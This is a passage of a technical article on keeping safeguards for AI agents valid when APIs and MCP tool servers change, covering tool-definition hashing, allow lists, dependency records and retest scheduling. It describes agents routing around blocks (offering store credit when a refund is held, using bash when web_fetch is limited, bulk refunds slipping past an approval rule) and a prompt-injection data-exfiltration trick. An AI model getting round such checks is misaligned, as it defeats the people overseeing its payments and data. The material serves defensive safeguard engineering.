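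Servers should also report their own name and version, such as "ExampleServer 1.0.0". Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) warns that nobody verifies this information and that clients should not rely on it for security decisions. It is still worth logging because a new version number is a reason to look for changes, although an unchanged one is no evidence that the tools are the same.

The most direct signal is the `notifications/tools/list_changed` notice. It contains no tool names or description of the change, so the client has to request the whole list again. A client receives these notices only if it opens a subscription and asks for them. Under Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* (2026), the server first confirms which types of notice it will send, so the client can detect immediately if tool notices are not included.

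A client can miss a change for several reasons:

- The specification says that servers "should" send the notice, not that they must.
- The Tools page ties the notice to changes in "the list of available tools". A developer could take that to mean only added and removed tools, and send nothing when a description changes.
- The July revision removed the redelivery of missed messages over HTTP, so a notice sent while the connection is down is lost.
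- Some clients ignore the notice. In *MCP*, a feature request on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, a user reports that its command-line version doesn't fetch the new list until the session restarts.

As a partial remedy, the July revision added to every tool list a time in milliseconds for which the client may treat the list as fresh. *TTL for List Results* (McCaffrey, 2026) calls this time an estimate, not a guarantee, and the server may change its tools sooner. The official Python library sends zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, so a zero may mean only that the developer never set a value.

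The Model Context Protocol (MCP) also has a deprecation policy, but it covers features of the protocol and not a server's tools, so the shop's developers could remove issue_refund overnight without breaking it. Protocol features must remain for at least twelve months after deprecation, or at least ninety days if they pose an active security risk. The Logging feature, for example, was deprecated on July 28, 2026, and could be removed in the first revision released a year or more later. Official SDKs must mark deprecated features in their code, but according to the policy, MCP messages carry no deprecation signal.

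| Signal | What it reports | Does it identify a changed tool? |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol revision | Incompatible changes to MCP | No, and tools can change without it |
| Server's version | A new release of the server software, if the developer updates the number | No |
| Tool-list notice | Something in the list changed | No |
| Freshness time | How long the client may reuse the list | No |
| Deprecation policy | Protocol features due for removal | No, it doesn't cover a server's tools |

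### Hashing each tool definition

None of these signals identifies the changed tool, so the client has to find it by comparison. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text, and in practice any edit to the text produces a different hash. The Python code below calculates a hash for each tool and compares two sets of hashes.

```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    kept = {k: v for k, v in tool.items() if k != "icons"}
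    text = json.dumps(kept, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()

def compare(old, new):   # each maps a tool to its hash
    added = new.keys() - old.keys()
    removed = old.keys() - new.keys()
    changed = {t for t in old.keys() & new.keys()
               if old[t] != new[t]}
    return added, removed, changed
```

Sorting the keys prevents false alarms when a server sends the same fields in a different order. The code leaves out icons, which don't affect a call, but keeps the display title because a person who approves calls may read it.

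A team could use the comparison as follows:

1. When the safeguard passes its tests, the client saves every tool definition and its hash with the result.
2. At the start of each session, meaning each run of the agent, the client fetches the list and compares it with the saved one.
3. The client repeats the comparison after every tool-list notice and every reconnection.
4. The model receives only the tools whose hashes match. The client holds back new and changed tools until the team has tested them.

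The last step works somewhat like a pin, but it fixes only the definitions. If the server adds an optional "currency" argument to issue_refund, old calls remain valid and a developer would call the change compatible, but the hash differs, so the client withholds the tool. Refunds then stop until someone runs the tests. A team that can't accept this could send a person every call to the changed tool in the meantime.

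The client should fetch the list with the agent's own credentials, because a server may offer different tools to different users. It must also request every page of a long list, or the tools on later pages will seem to have disappeared. If a gateway stores tool lists, the client may be comparing an old copy. Servers can also send general instructions for the model, separately from the tool definitions, and the client needs to hash these instructions too.

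Some changes to definitions affect a safeguard without affecting the agent. A definition can require the client to copy an argument into an HTTP header, where a gateway can read it easily. Suppose the gateway reads refund amounts from such a header and holds any refund above $200, and a later definition drops the copying instruction. Refunds still work, but the header the gateway relies on no longer contains the amount. The edit would change the hash because the instruction is part of the argument schema.

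### How many alarms to expect

*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 195 working servers with 2,766 tools. The median server had 8 tools and the largest had 300. Storing and comparing this many hashes takes almost no computing resources, so the main work is deciding what to do about the differences.

*SchemaCaps* (2026) compared 565 pairs of successive releases from 39 server packages and found 907 added tools, or about 1.6 per pair. It also found compatible updates that widen what an agent can do. For example, a server for automating mobile devices added two arguments for local file paths to 37 existing tools. Two packages accounted for most of these updates, so a team may see none for months and then dozens at once.

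Many other notices will concern wording. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) lists changes ranging from edited descriptions to newly required arguments and removed tools. Edited descriptions warrant testing because the model reads them to decide when to use a tool. A team can start with a short set of tests for these edits and run the full set if the agent's choices change.

Annotations are little help in deciding which new tools to test first. Of the 194 servers in the random sample that had tools, 122 annotated none of them. MCP also requires clients to distrust annotations from servers they don't trust, since the server's developer writes them.

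### What an unchanged hash can hide

A hash covers a tool's definition, not the program behind it. If issue_refund starts to read "amount" in the customer's currency and the description never mentioned a currency, the hash stays the same. It also stays the same if the server starts calling a different API endpoint or retrying failed refunds automatically. Chen and colleagues studied silent changes of this kind in programming languages.

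A team that runs its own tool server can pin the exact release of the server package. This keeps the server's code from changing, but the API it calls can still change. If the provider runs the server, the team can't pin the release.

*ETDI* (2025) proposes a partial solution to "rug pulls", in which a provider changes a tool after a user has approved it. The provider would cryptographically sign each tool definition and include a semantic version number and a list of required permissions. The definition could also include a hash of the API's contract, for example one calculated from its OpenAPI description. If a shop added a "refund" field to order cancellations in its API, the contract hash would change even if the tool's description did not.

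This would give a safeguard team information that MCP lacks, but only if the provider keeps the contract accurate. Like any comparison of API descriptions, it could also miss the switch of currency, which the team would then find only by making test calls and checking their effects.

### What happens when a similar tool appears

Adding a tool can also change how an agent uses its existing tools. In *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift*, Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this mainly on Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. They used 300 tasks from DICE-BENCH, where a request emerges from a conversation among several people, and 200 from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which uses single requests across many kinds of API.

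The model attempted each task with the original tools, then again after the researchers changed how the tools were presented but not what they did. The researchers added outdated examples or marketing language to descriptions, renamed and reordered arguments, and put extra tools with overlapping descriptions beside the right one. They added one extra tool to DICE-BENCH tasks and three to BFCL tasks.

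With all the changes applied together, the model solved 71.7% of the DICE-BENCH tasks and 58.0% of the BFCL tasks. On BFCL, 45 of its 84 errors were on tasks it had solved before the changes, so its earlier score was at most 80.5%. Separate runs on DICE-BENCH measured the effect of each type of change alone.

| Change | Correct before | Correct after | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
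| Descriptions edited | 76.0% | 74.7% | 1.3 |
| Arguments renamed and reordered | 76.7% | 76.0% | 0.7 |
| One similar tool added | 75.7% | 71.0% | 4.7 |
| All of these | 76.3% | 71.3% | 5.0 |

The added tool caused the largest drop, 4.7 points, or 14 of the 300 tasks. The edited descriptions lowered the score by four tasks and the arguments by two. The "before" scores differed by up to three tasks between runs even though the tools were identical, so the two smaller drops may be noise.

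The experiment probably overstates the effect on a typical agent. Each DICE-BENCH task originally came with only one tool, so adding another introduced a choice between tools. An agent with 40 tools may be less affected by a 41st, although tool selection tends to get worse as lists grow, according to the Model Context Protocol's roadmap. Stronger models are also less affected. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, now an old model, fell only from 86.5% to 84.0% on BFCL.

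The researchers designed the changes themselves instead of taking them from real releases, but compared these changes with 11 changelog entries from Stripe and the note-taking service Notion. Six entries matched the researchers' edits to descriptions and arguments, and three resembled the added tools. The other two were larger redesigns that the experiment didn't cover.

The study measures task accuracy, not safety, and most of the errors it found would not have moved any money. On the BFCL tasks the model had solved before, all 45 new errors were invalid or incomplete calls, which a simple check of the arguments would reject. On DICE-BENCH, the same was true of 20 of 22. A valid call to the wrong tool would worry a safeguard team more, and the experiment gives little evidence of how often that happens.

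When the researchers sent the validation errors back to the model for another attempt, its scores rose to 81.3% on DICE-BENCH and 80.5% on BFCL. This automatic repair helps the agent's users, but it also means that calls that would have failed now run. The paper warns that it could mask an attack in which someone adds a malicious tool, and recommends checking where new tools come from.

### Why an added tool calls for a retest

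Under semantic versioning, a new tool belongs in a minor release because existing calls still work. But the list of tools is part of the input that determines an agent's next call. The 60 scripted attacks from March tested the model with the March list, so their results may not hold for a longer list.

Suppose the shop's server adds a tool called issue_store_credit, described as a fast way to compensate a customer. The safeguard still holds every issue_refund call above $200 for human review, so a test of that rule alone would pass. But when a refund is held, the model may now offer $900 in store credit instead. To check for this, the team has to repeat the old attacks with the new tool available and record whether the rule works and which tool the model chooses. It also needs new attacks that ask for store credit directly.

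The retest should include the tools from every server the agent uses, because the model chooses from all of them. A payments company's server might add a tool that resembles issue_refund while the shop's own server stays the same. Tool names need to be unique only within one server, so the client should store each hash under the server's address and the tool's name. Otherwise, two tools called "search" could overwrite each other's records, and the comparison could miss a change.

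## Safety-relevant changes that no signal announces

Hashing a tool list reveals an added tool even if old calls still work. Most other signals warn of breaking changes, whereas a safeguard team needs to know about safety-relevant ones. The refund example shows how these two kinds of change overlap.

| | Alters the safety of an action | Does not |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks client programs | The shop renames "amount" in its responses, and the monitor adds up zeros | The shop removes POST /refunds, and refunds stop |
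| Breaks no client program | The shop adds POST /refunds/bulk, which the approval rule doesn't cover | The shop adds each product's weight to its order data |

Version numbers and deprecation notices are meant to flag the changes in the top row, but they miss many of them. Changes in the lower-left cell are harder to catch because providers class them as compatible and may mention them only in a changelog, or not at all.

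### Compatible changes that get past the refund rule

Suppose POST /refunds/bulk takes a list of refunds and pays them all at once. The approval rule matches only POST /refunds, so a bulk call with 50 refunds of $180 pays out $9,000 with no human involved. Matching every path that starts with /refunds may not fix this, because the rule reads one "amount" at the top of the request, while a bulk request has its amounts inside a list. If the rule treats a missing amount as zero, it will still let the call through.

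Shopify's refund calls also put amounts in different places. Store credit has its own parameter, while a sample call to *returnProcess* refunds $25.99 through a nested part of the request called financialTransfer. The sample response contains only the return's ID and a list of errors, so a monitor that adds up amounts from responses would find none. The call requires the write_returns permission, whose name doesn't suggest that it covers payments.

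New optional parameters can also weaken a safeguard. According to Shopify's *2026-01* (2026), apps can now backdate a refund's processing time, for example to record a refund made offline. If the shop offered this option and its monitor grouped refunds by processing date, an agent could pay one customer $540 in a day without an alert by dating $180 of it to the day before. Shopify also has a parameter, off by default, that allows over-refunding, for customers who received store credit and then want their money back on the original card. A team that relies on the API to refuse excessive refunds should block this parameter.

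A filter can miss new enum values. Suppose POST /refunds has a "destination" field that accepts "card" or "bank_account", and a filter sends every "bank_account" refund to a human. If the shop adds "gift_card", the filter lets gift card refunds through without review. A filter that sent every refund except those to "card" to a human would have caught them. Shopify added a similar destination on May 20, 2025, when it began letting apps refund to store credit even if the customer had paid another way (*Shopify's Apps now permitted to issue refunds to store credit*).

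Advice for client programs can make unannounced changes easier to miss. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* advised developers to pass through event types they don't recognize and ignore unexpected fields, so that their integrations keep working. A safeguard should also keep running, but it should raise an alert when it encounters an unknown value, because that value may represent an action nobody has tested.

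A changed default is the hardest case because the request stays the same. Suppose POST /refunds has an optional "include_shipping" field, and the shop changes its default from false to true. A request for $190 now pays out $215, including $25 for shipping. This exceeds the $200 limit, but the rule still checks only the $190 in the request. The agent's tool can avoid this by always sending "include_shipping": false, as long as the provider continues to honour it. Shopify removed such a choice on March 1, 2026. Since then, its API has treated the "unprocessed" parameter as true for all merchants, whatever the caller sends, and has recorded the sales from a return only when the return is processed. A monitor that checks those records when a return is created could now check too early.

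In Serbout and Pautasso's data, 2,881 of the 16,053 version changes added at least one path, about twice as many as removed a path without first deprecating it. Nobody has counted how many of the new paths let clients bypass a safeguard.

### Block lists and allow lists

Calls to a new endpoint get past a block list, which stops only the calls it names. An allow list would stop them or hold them for approval, because it lets through only the calls it names. The shop's refund rule works like a block list, because any call it doesn't mention goes through.

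An allow list protects against more kinds of change if it also covers fields and their values.

| Change at the shop | Block list | Allow list of endpoints | Allow list of endpoints, fields and values |
|---|---|---|---|
| New POST /refunds/bulk | Passes | Stopped | Stopped |
| New "refund" field on order cancellations | Passes | Passes | Stopped |
| New "gift_card" destination | Passes | Passes | Stopped |
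| Shipping included by default | Passes | Passes | Passes |

No list catches the last change, because the request contains nothing new. Only a test call would reveal it.

Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs agents on Anthropic's servers, supports both kinds of list. According to Anthropic's guide to agent tools, a developer can enable the whole set of built-in tools and disable a few, or disable the whole set and enable a few. If Anthropic added a tool to the set, only agents configured the first way would get it. However, the set has a date in its name, so Anthropic might put new tools in a new set instead. According to Anthropic's *Permission policies*, tools from MCP servers wait for a person's approval by default, so that tools added to a server later can't run unapproved. Built-in tools run without approval by default.

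An allow list can still grow if someone else maintains part of it. Managed Agents has a setting that lets an agent's sandbox, the isolated computer where it runs programs, reach the sites that supply software packages. Anthropic's *Cloud environment setup* lists GitHub and other code hosts among these sites and states that Anthropic can change the list. The June 2026 edition mentioned only public package registries. A team that turned the setting on in June may not have considered that an agent could post data to a code host.

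Allow lists take more work to maintain than block lists. They block even harmless new fields until someone reviews them, and an API with hundreds of operations needs a long list. The work is worthwhile for agents that can pay out money, delete data or grant access, because a missing entry causes a failed call rather than the loss that a gap in a block list can cause.

### When an endpoint is removed

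Removing POST /refunds is harmless only if the agent then stops pursuing the refund. If a customer is still waiting for $900, the agent may try to cancel the order, issue store credit or use POST /refunds/bulk. Anthropic warns that an agent may retry "in a different way after a site blocks a request" and that model behaviour is not a security control.

A team can rehearse removing POST /refunds before the sunset date by making it return a 410 error in a test environment, sending the agent ordinary refund requests, and recording every call the agent tries next. Any call that could pay out money outside the safeguard needs a rule before the real endpoint is removed.

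### Seventy items from Anthropic's release notes

Anthropic's release notes for its developer platform offer a small sample of real changes. The entries for September and October 2026 contain 70 bulleted items, which can be sorted with three questions:

1. Does the item name a new version? This includes a new API date, SDK or command-line release, model, or dated label that a request must contain, such as a beta header.
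2. Does it give advance notice, with the change coming at least one day after the date of the entry?
3. Does it change what an agent can do or what a monitor sees, for a customer who edits nothing? Features that someone must switch on don't count. Neither do changes to price, speed or availability, or requests that simply start to fail.

| Item | Number | Of these, changed an agent's actions or a monitor's data |
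|---|---|---|
| Names a new version | 30 | 0 |
| Gives advance notice | 2 | 0 |
| Neither | 38 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 10 |

A team that retested only after a new version or an advance notice would have missed all ten changes. None of the ten came with a new version, partly because the third question excludes changes tied to a new model or beta header, which reach only customers who select it. But pinning everything would not have been enough, because there was no named version that a customer could stay on to avoid any of the ten changes.

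These are the ten items.

| Entry | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| September 10 | Tool-call events show how the server evaluated each call | Monitor sees more |
| September 14 | A response field gains an entry type that can reveal edits to a conversation's history | Monitor sees more |
| September 18 | Compliance API adds transcripts from Claude in Chrome | Monitor sees more |
| September 24 | Activity feed stops returning file names | Monitor sees less |
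| October 7 | A sandbox's list of allowed hosts also limits the agent's web tools | Agent can do less |
| October 7 | web_fetch opens only URLs already seen in the session | Agent can do less |
| October 8 | Compliance API returns more kinds of chat | Monitor sees more |
| October 20 | web_fetch follows the organization's domain restrictions | Agent can do less |
| October 20 | Web search follows the organization's settings | Agent can do less |
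| October 21 | User profiles show whether Anthropic has restricted an end customer | Monitor sees more |

None of the ten let an agent do anything new unless the agent was edited. This assumes the agent uses a fixed set of tools, since one that writes its own requests could also try new endpoints.

Two months of one provider's notes are not a representative sample. Anthropic's customers build agents, so its notes probably contain more changes of this kind than a shipping company's would. Another reader might sort some items differently. The hardest item to classify is a rise in the maximum request size from 32 MB to 128 MB, which doesn't count here but would matter to a filter that inspects only the first 32 MB. Anthropic also edits the notes after publication, and the current page has two items for September 3 where an earlier copy has one.

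### File names disappear from the activity feed

Companies use Anthropic's Compliance API to review how their staff use Claude. The API's Activity Feed lists events such as sign-ins, chats and file uploads. On September 24, the feed stopped returning the titles of artifacts (pieces of content Claude creates) and the names of files and project documents.

Suppose a monitor raises an alert when someone uploads a file with "payroll" in its name. The name field is now empty or missing, so the monitor never raises the alert, and it logs no error. The name was an obvious field to use, since Anthropic's guide in June gave "filename" as an example of the fields on file events.

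The current edition of Anthropic's *Query the Activity Feed* says that file names are also gone from events recorded before September 24. A monitor can look up a name by the file's ID, using a key with permission to read user data, but not after someone has deleted the file. Events appear in the feed within a minute, so the monitor should look up each name as soon as the event arrives. Otherwise, a person could upload payroll data and delete it an hour later, before the monitor had looked up the file's name.

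Only teams that kept their own copy of the feed still have all the old names. Anthropic's *Design your compliance integration* recommends exporting data in certain cases, such as when a company must keep activity records for more than six years, and otherwise advises against keeping a parallel copy. A team that followed this advice and kept no copy can no longer replay its old events to test a monitor that reads file names.

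Anthropic's entry gives no reason for the change, but it was probably privacy, since file names can reveal personal information and reading them now requires a more powerful key. The change seems to conflict with Anthropic's promise to preserve existing output parameters within an API version. That promise may not have covered the feed, since the sample requests in the June guide didn't specify a version. Either way, the team's pinned version would not have protected the monitor.

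### Two limits on web access

The October 7 change to web_fetch protects against data theft. A web page can contain hidden instructions for an agent to put a customer's card number in a web address and open it, which sends the number to the attacker's server. In Managed Agents, web_fetch now opens only addresses that have appeared in a user's message, a search result or a previously fetched page. It won't open addresses that appear only in the model's output, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), an attached document or the output of another tool.

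Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* describes a similar rule for its general API and warns that some risk remains. For example, an attacker could put ten links on a page, one for each digit, and instruct the agent to open them in the order of the card number's digits. The rule would allow these requests because every address would have appeared on a page the agent had fetched.

The web search change reached the release notes late. According to the October 20 entry, agents have followed the organization's "Allow web search" setting since October 6 and its domain restrictions since October 14, so the entry appeared 14 and 6 days after those changes took effect. A team that ran its tests on October 10 could have seen an agent's searches fail and found no explanation in the changelog until October 20.

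The entry also implies that agents did not follow these settings before October. An administrator who had turned off web search for the organization might have believed that no agent could search, even though Managed Agents sessions still could. Only a test that attempted a real search would have shown this.

### Why tighter limits still call for a retest

Both changes make agents safer, but an agent that meets a new limit may find a less guarded way around it. Suppose the shop's agent runs on Managed Agents and its system prompt contains the address of the returns policy. Since October 7, web_fetch has been unable to open that address unless it also appears in a place the new rule allows. The agent might guess what the policy says, or try to download the page with bash, a tool that runs commands in the sandbox. The new rule doesn't cover bash, and bash commands run without approval by default.

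A developer who fixes the problem can also widen the agent's access. The sandbox's list of allowed hosts now affects the web tools, which it did not do in June, as Anthropic's guide stated then. If the agent can no longer open a supplier's website, the obvious fix is to add the site to the list, but this also lets every program in the sandbox reach it. The agent, which could previously only read the site with web_fetch, may then be able to post data there.

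Old tests can also keep passing, but for a different reason. Suppose the shop's own filter used to stop one of the 60 attacks from March, which tries to send out a card number in a web address. Anthropic's limit may now stop that attack even if the filter has broken. The team should record which safeguard stopped each attack, and repeat this one through bash to check that the filter still works.

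### What providers could do

Providers have good reasons to keep additive changes easy to release. Shopify's developer changelog has 73 entries for October 2026, of which 8 are labelled "Breaking changes", 5 "Action required" and 1 "Deprecated". If each of the other 59 needed months of notice, customers would wait much longer for new features, and Shopify would be delaying them to protect safeguards it knows nothing about. Delay can also reduce safety. If Anthropic had given 60 days' notice of its web_fetch limit, agents would have been exposed to the attack for that much longer.

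Customers couldn't run a full retest for every addition, since Shopify alone publishes more than two changelog entries a day. Providers therefore concentrate their warnings on changes that break programs. Anthropic promises at least a week's notice of breaking changes to some experimental features of *Claude Managed Agents*, but doesn't mention other kinds of changes.

Unlabelled changelog entries can matter to a safeguard. For example, Shopify published one in October headed "Exclusive > timestamp filters exclude the full second". A monitor that repeatedly queries for refunds later than the last one it retrieved could miss another refund made in the same second.

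One possible remedy is a changelog label for changes in what an action does. Providers could apply it to entries that:

- add a way to move money, delete data, send messages or grant access
- change the effect or limits of an existing call
- remove data that a monitor may read

In the Anthropic sample, the last two rules would pick out five of the ten changes: the four limits on agents and the missing file names. The other five give monitors more data and are less urgent. Shopify could easily add such a label because its changelog entries already have machine-readable fields for the affected API, the effective date and whether developers need to act.

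But a label depends on the writer's judgement. Shopify's *New GraphQL fields for return management* (2025) is marked as requiring no action, yet it has a section headed "Breaking change". Under that heading, Shopify deprecates a field that returns only the first of several items in an exchange, so a monitor that relies on that field could undercount. Changelog writers also don't know what their customers' safeguards check. A team should therefore retest sooner when an entry has the label, but shouldn't skip a test because the label is missing. It can measure the label's recall by sorting a few months of past entries by hand.

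A label also needs to arrive early enough to be useful. Shopify created that entry on June 17, 2025, but published it on July 1, when the change took effect. Publishing it when it was ready would have given customers two weeks' notice with almost no extra work.

For the riskiest additions, a new permission is better than a label because it works even if nobody reads the changelog. The Claude Tag API, which Anthropic released on October 23, can change Claude's settings in a company's Slack channels, but only with a key that the organization's primary owner has created with the write:claude_tag permission. If the shop protected POST /refunds/bulk in the same way, the agent could not use it until someone granted the permission, and the team could require a retest first. Providers are unlikely to accept this for every addition because customers would have to do more before using a new feature,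 but the extra step is reasonable for endpoints that move money.

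## Turning a signal into a scheduled retest

Few providers protect risky additions with a new permission, so a safeguard team has to schedule its own tests from the signals it receives. The process has eight steps:

1. Save a dependency record with each test result, listing the versions, endpoints and fields on which the result depended.
2. Collect signals from live API responses, API description files, tool servers and changelogs.
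3. Convert them to one format.
4. Match each signal to the dependency records.
5. Grade each match by the worst harm the agent could do if the safeguard no longer worked.
6. Work out the latest date on which the retest can start.
7. Run the retest.
8. Restore, narrow or withdraw the agent's permission, depending on the result.

In pseudocode:

```
when a signal arrives:
    change = common_format(signal)
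    for record in dependency_records:
        if could_affect(change, record):
            grade = worst_harm(change, record)
            latest = (change.first_difference
                      - test_time - repair_time - margin)
            schedule_retest(record, change, grade,
                            start_by = max(today, latest))

every day:
    for each scheduled retest that has not passed:
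        if today >= change.first_difference:
            tighten_permission(record, grade)
    for record in dependency_records:
        if record.age >= fallback_interval(record):
            retest(record)

when a retest ends:
    a person restores, narrows or withdraws the permission
```

The program can start a test or tighten a permission without asking anyone. Only a person can loosen one.

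### The dependency record

The March test of the refund safeguard could have produced this record:

```
safeguard:    refund approval rule and daily monitor
tested:       2026-03-12, stopped or reported 60 of 60 attacks
agent:        model name, system prompt, saved memories and skills
API version:  2026-03-01, set by the gateway
calls:        POST /refunds, GET /orders/{id}
reads:        "amount" in the request and in the response
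tools:        issue_refund (hash 7c1e...), find_order (hash 09ab...)
assumes:      amounts are in US dollars
              an error means that no money moved
              no other operation pays out money
```

Programmers keep similar records to avoid running every test after every edit. In regression test selection, a tool records which parts of a program each test uses, then reruns only the tests that use an edited part. *Efficient Incremental Code Coverage Analysis for Regression Test Suites* (2024) calls records at the level of files or classes a "sweet spot", because finer ones select fewer unnecessary tests but usually take more work to collect. API records involve the same trade-off. If a record names only "the shop's API", every notice from the shop will match it. A record that lists fields takes longer to write, but it lets the team ignore changes to fields the test doesn't use,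 such as product weights. Logging the test run fills in most of the calls and fields automatically, and a person adds the assumptions.

Test selection works well for programs because the tool can detect which files changed, but an agent team has no access to the code on a provider's server. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* (2026) describes the same difficulty with retrained machine-learning models, whose changes in behaviour are "invisible to dependency graphs".

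A list of what a test used also can't match an endpoint added after the test. To cover this gap, the team can turn the last line of the refund record into a search, so that the record matches any new operation or optional field concerning refunds, orders, payments or store credit.

Saved memories and skills belong in the record because they can contain details of an old version of the API. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (Qian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical reimbursement agent whose API replaces the field "retention_days" with "report_retention_policy". An agent with no saved skills may get an error and stop. Another agent, with a saved skill for monthly reports, may keep working out retention periods from the old field and reuse them in later compliance checks. A retest that starts with a fresh agent would miss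 the second problem, so the team should load a copy of the live agent's memories and skills.

Even a perfect record only shows the team when to repeat a test. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026), which applies dependency records to code review, notes that a sound policy for repeating checks can "consistently preserve the result of an inadequate check". If none of the 60 attacks tried to cancel an order, rerunning them on the right day won't reveal that cancellations now pay out money.

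### Tracing the calls an agent makes

To match a signal to an agent, the team must know which API calls the agent makes. Bonorden and van Hoorn's *Detecting Usage of Deprecated Web APIs via Tracing* presents a program that finds deprecated calls by monitoring a client as it runs. The program works in two stages and uses OpenTelemetry, a free set of tools for recording what running software does.

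In the first stage, OpenTelemetry records the web address, HTTP method and selected response headers of every call. In the second, a detection program checks for deprecations in the recorded headers, the API's OpenAPI description and a database of known ones. No such public database existed, so the researchers wrote a small one for demonstration. The program lists each deprecated call with the reason, such as a Sunset header or a flag in the description.

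They tried the method on a sample pet-store API, a fictitious insurance company's system and a small client and server of their own. It found 95% of the deprecated calls, with no false positives. All the misses were in the pet-store project, where it found only 75%, because OpenTelemetry's automatic recording did not cover one way of making calls with a common Java library.

The researchers had themselves added the deprecations to these systems, so the 95% measures how well the program matches calls to signals, not how often real providers send them.

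Monitoring an agent's API calls works better than searching its code for them. Bonorden and van Hoorn report that an earlier code-searching method found 77% of the deprecated calls to Instagram's API and 94% of those to GitHub's. That method would do much worse on an agent with a general-purpose HTTP tool, because the model writes the address at runtime and the code may not contain it.

A safeguard team would need to adapt the method:

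- OpenTelemetry records calls from inside the client program, so it could miss a call that the agent makes with a shell command. A gateway that all traffic must pass through would catch it. Bonorden and van Hoorn suggest research into a similar arrangement, with a proxy server that reads the traffic.
- The program removes the query, the part of a web address that holds parameters, before it looks for a match. A safeguard team should keep the parameter names, and log the fields in request bodies too, because a new optional parameter can be the dangerous part of a call.
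- The program treats any Sunset header as proof of deprecation, so it needs an exception for temporary resources such as pending orders.

Zalando's API guidelines say that developers must not start using deprecated APIs. A gateway can apply this rule to an agent by blocking any deprecated operation that isn't already in the dependency record.

### Converting and matching signals

The common format needs the source, the scope (which part of the API the signal covers), the kind of change, the announcement date, the first day on which behaviour may differ, the end date, the replacement and the original text. Most signals supply only some of these.

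| Signal | Scope | First day behaviour may differ | Left for the team to find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecation header | The resource that returned it, unless the documentation says otherwise | The date in the header | The replacement |
| Sunset header | The same | The date in the header at the latest | Whether the resource was only temporary |
| OpenAPI flag | One operation, parameter or field | Unknown | A date, if the provider gives one anywhere |
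| Changed hash of a tool definition | One tool | Today | Whether the tool itself works differently |
| Changelog entry | Whatever the text names | A date in the text, if there is one | Whether the program extracted it correctly |

If a flag's date is unknown, the safest value is today, which means the team runs one retest early. Wilde similarly advises clients to read a Sunset date in the past as meaning that the resource may disappear at any time.

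When several signals refer to the same change, the program should merge them and keep the earliest date. If a provider later postpones the change, a person should confirm the new date before the program delays the retest.

Matching can go wrong when a header covers more than the resource it appears on. If a Deprecation header on the API's home document covers the whole API, a program that matches only exact addresses will find no record for it and discard the warning. The team should store each provider's scope rules and, where they are unclear, match the signal to every record for that API.

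Web addresses can also be ambiguous. As Bonorden and van Hoorn point out, example.com/api/v2/resource/5 could be item /resource/5 in an API based at /api/v2, or item /v2/resource/5 in an API based at /api. A program needs the base address from the API description to tell which one a notice refers to.

Another common error is to match too many notices. Most concern calls that the agent has never made, and a team that retested for all of them would soon start ignoring them. But the filter should keep any notice about a call the agent could make with its tools and credentials, even if it has never made that call. In July 2026, for example, Cloudflare announced that it was moving the operations of Workers KV, a data store, from addresses containing /workers/namespaces/ to addresses containing /storage/kv/namespaces/. The two sets were interchangeable until October 15, so a rule that blocked DELETE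 calls under the old address would not have stopped the same deletion under the new one, even if the agent had never deleted anything.

Deprecation headers are easiest to miss on rare calls, because a client sees a header only when it makes the call. Suppose an agent closes customer accounts about twice a year, at random times, and the provider sends a Deprecation header for 90 days before changing how closure works. There is about a 61% chance that the agent closes no accounts in those 90 days and so never receives the header. The team can make the call once a month in a test environment and log the headers, although a provider may send them only from its live servers. For dangerous calls, the team should also check the API description and the changelog.

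### Permission while a retest is pending

The grade depends on what the agent could do after the change, which may differ from what the notice is about. A notice about cancelling orders gets a high grade if cancellations can now pay out money. The intervals and restrictions below are examples.

| Grade | Example of an action | Restriction until the retest passes | Fallback retest |
|---|---|---|---|
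| High | Paying a refund, deleting data, granting access | A person approves every call | Every 30 days |
| Medium | Adding a note to an order | A daily limit, with a person checking a sample | Every 90 days |
| Low | Looking up a public price | None beyond logging | Every 180 days |

The restriction starts on the first day behaviour may differ, because the old test result should remain valid until then. Replacement endpoints are often already live when the notice is published, so the gateway should hold calls to them from that day.

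Human approval is practical for a short time. If the shop's agent makes 40 refunds a day and each approval takes two minutes, five days of testing need 200 approvals, or just under seven hours of work. A month would take 40 hours. A team that starts its retests on time can avoid most of this work.

### The latest start date

A retest may find a fault, so the team needs time to repair it before the change arrives:

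latest start = first day behaviour may differ − test time − repair time − margin

Cloudflare's DNS notice of July 27, 2026 gives October 26 as the first day on which responses may differ. If the team needs 5 days for testing, 14 for repairs and a 7-day margin, it has to start the retest 26 days earlier, by September 30. That is 65 days after the announcement, which leaves time to fit the work around other tasks.

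If the team counted back from the end-of-life date, November 23, it would start on October 28, two days after the first accounts could have received the new responses.

On September 30, however, the API does not yet return the new value, so the team has to edit saved responses, replacing "cloudflare.standard" with "cloudflare.advanced", and feed them to the monitor. The team should also test the approval rule, because if it holds only requests that set the old foundation_dns field, an agent could make the same change through the new value without approval. The team should repeat the tests on its live account after November 2, when the week-long rollout should have finished.

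Short notice can make the schedule impossible to meet. Google gave 18 days' notice before it shut down its first Antigravity agent on October 5. By the same formula, retesting should have started by September 9, eight days before the announcement. A team that started on the day of the notice and needed all its repair time would finish on October 6. It would have to restrict the agent for at least a day, or longer if the repair ran late.

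Repair time is the least certain part of the formula. A team with records of past repairs could use the time within which it finished 90% of them. The average is too short to use, because many repairs take longer.

### Testing again after migration

After a retest finds a fault, someone edits the agent's tool or the monitor to work with the new API. This edit needs its own test because it can be wrong without causing an error. Language models now make many such edits. In the repair study by Chen and colleagues, adding one input written from the release note cut the share of wrong repairs that passed a check from 41% to 6.5%, and the check still rejected only 1% of correct repairs.

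The study had 73 tasks, including 7 controls that no change affected. In the main experiment, each repair was a choice from a menu of code fragments, so the researchers could run every possible repair against hidden tests.

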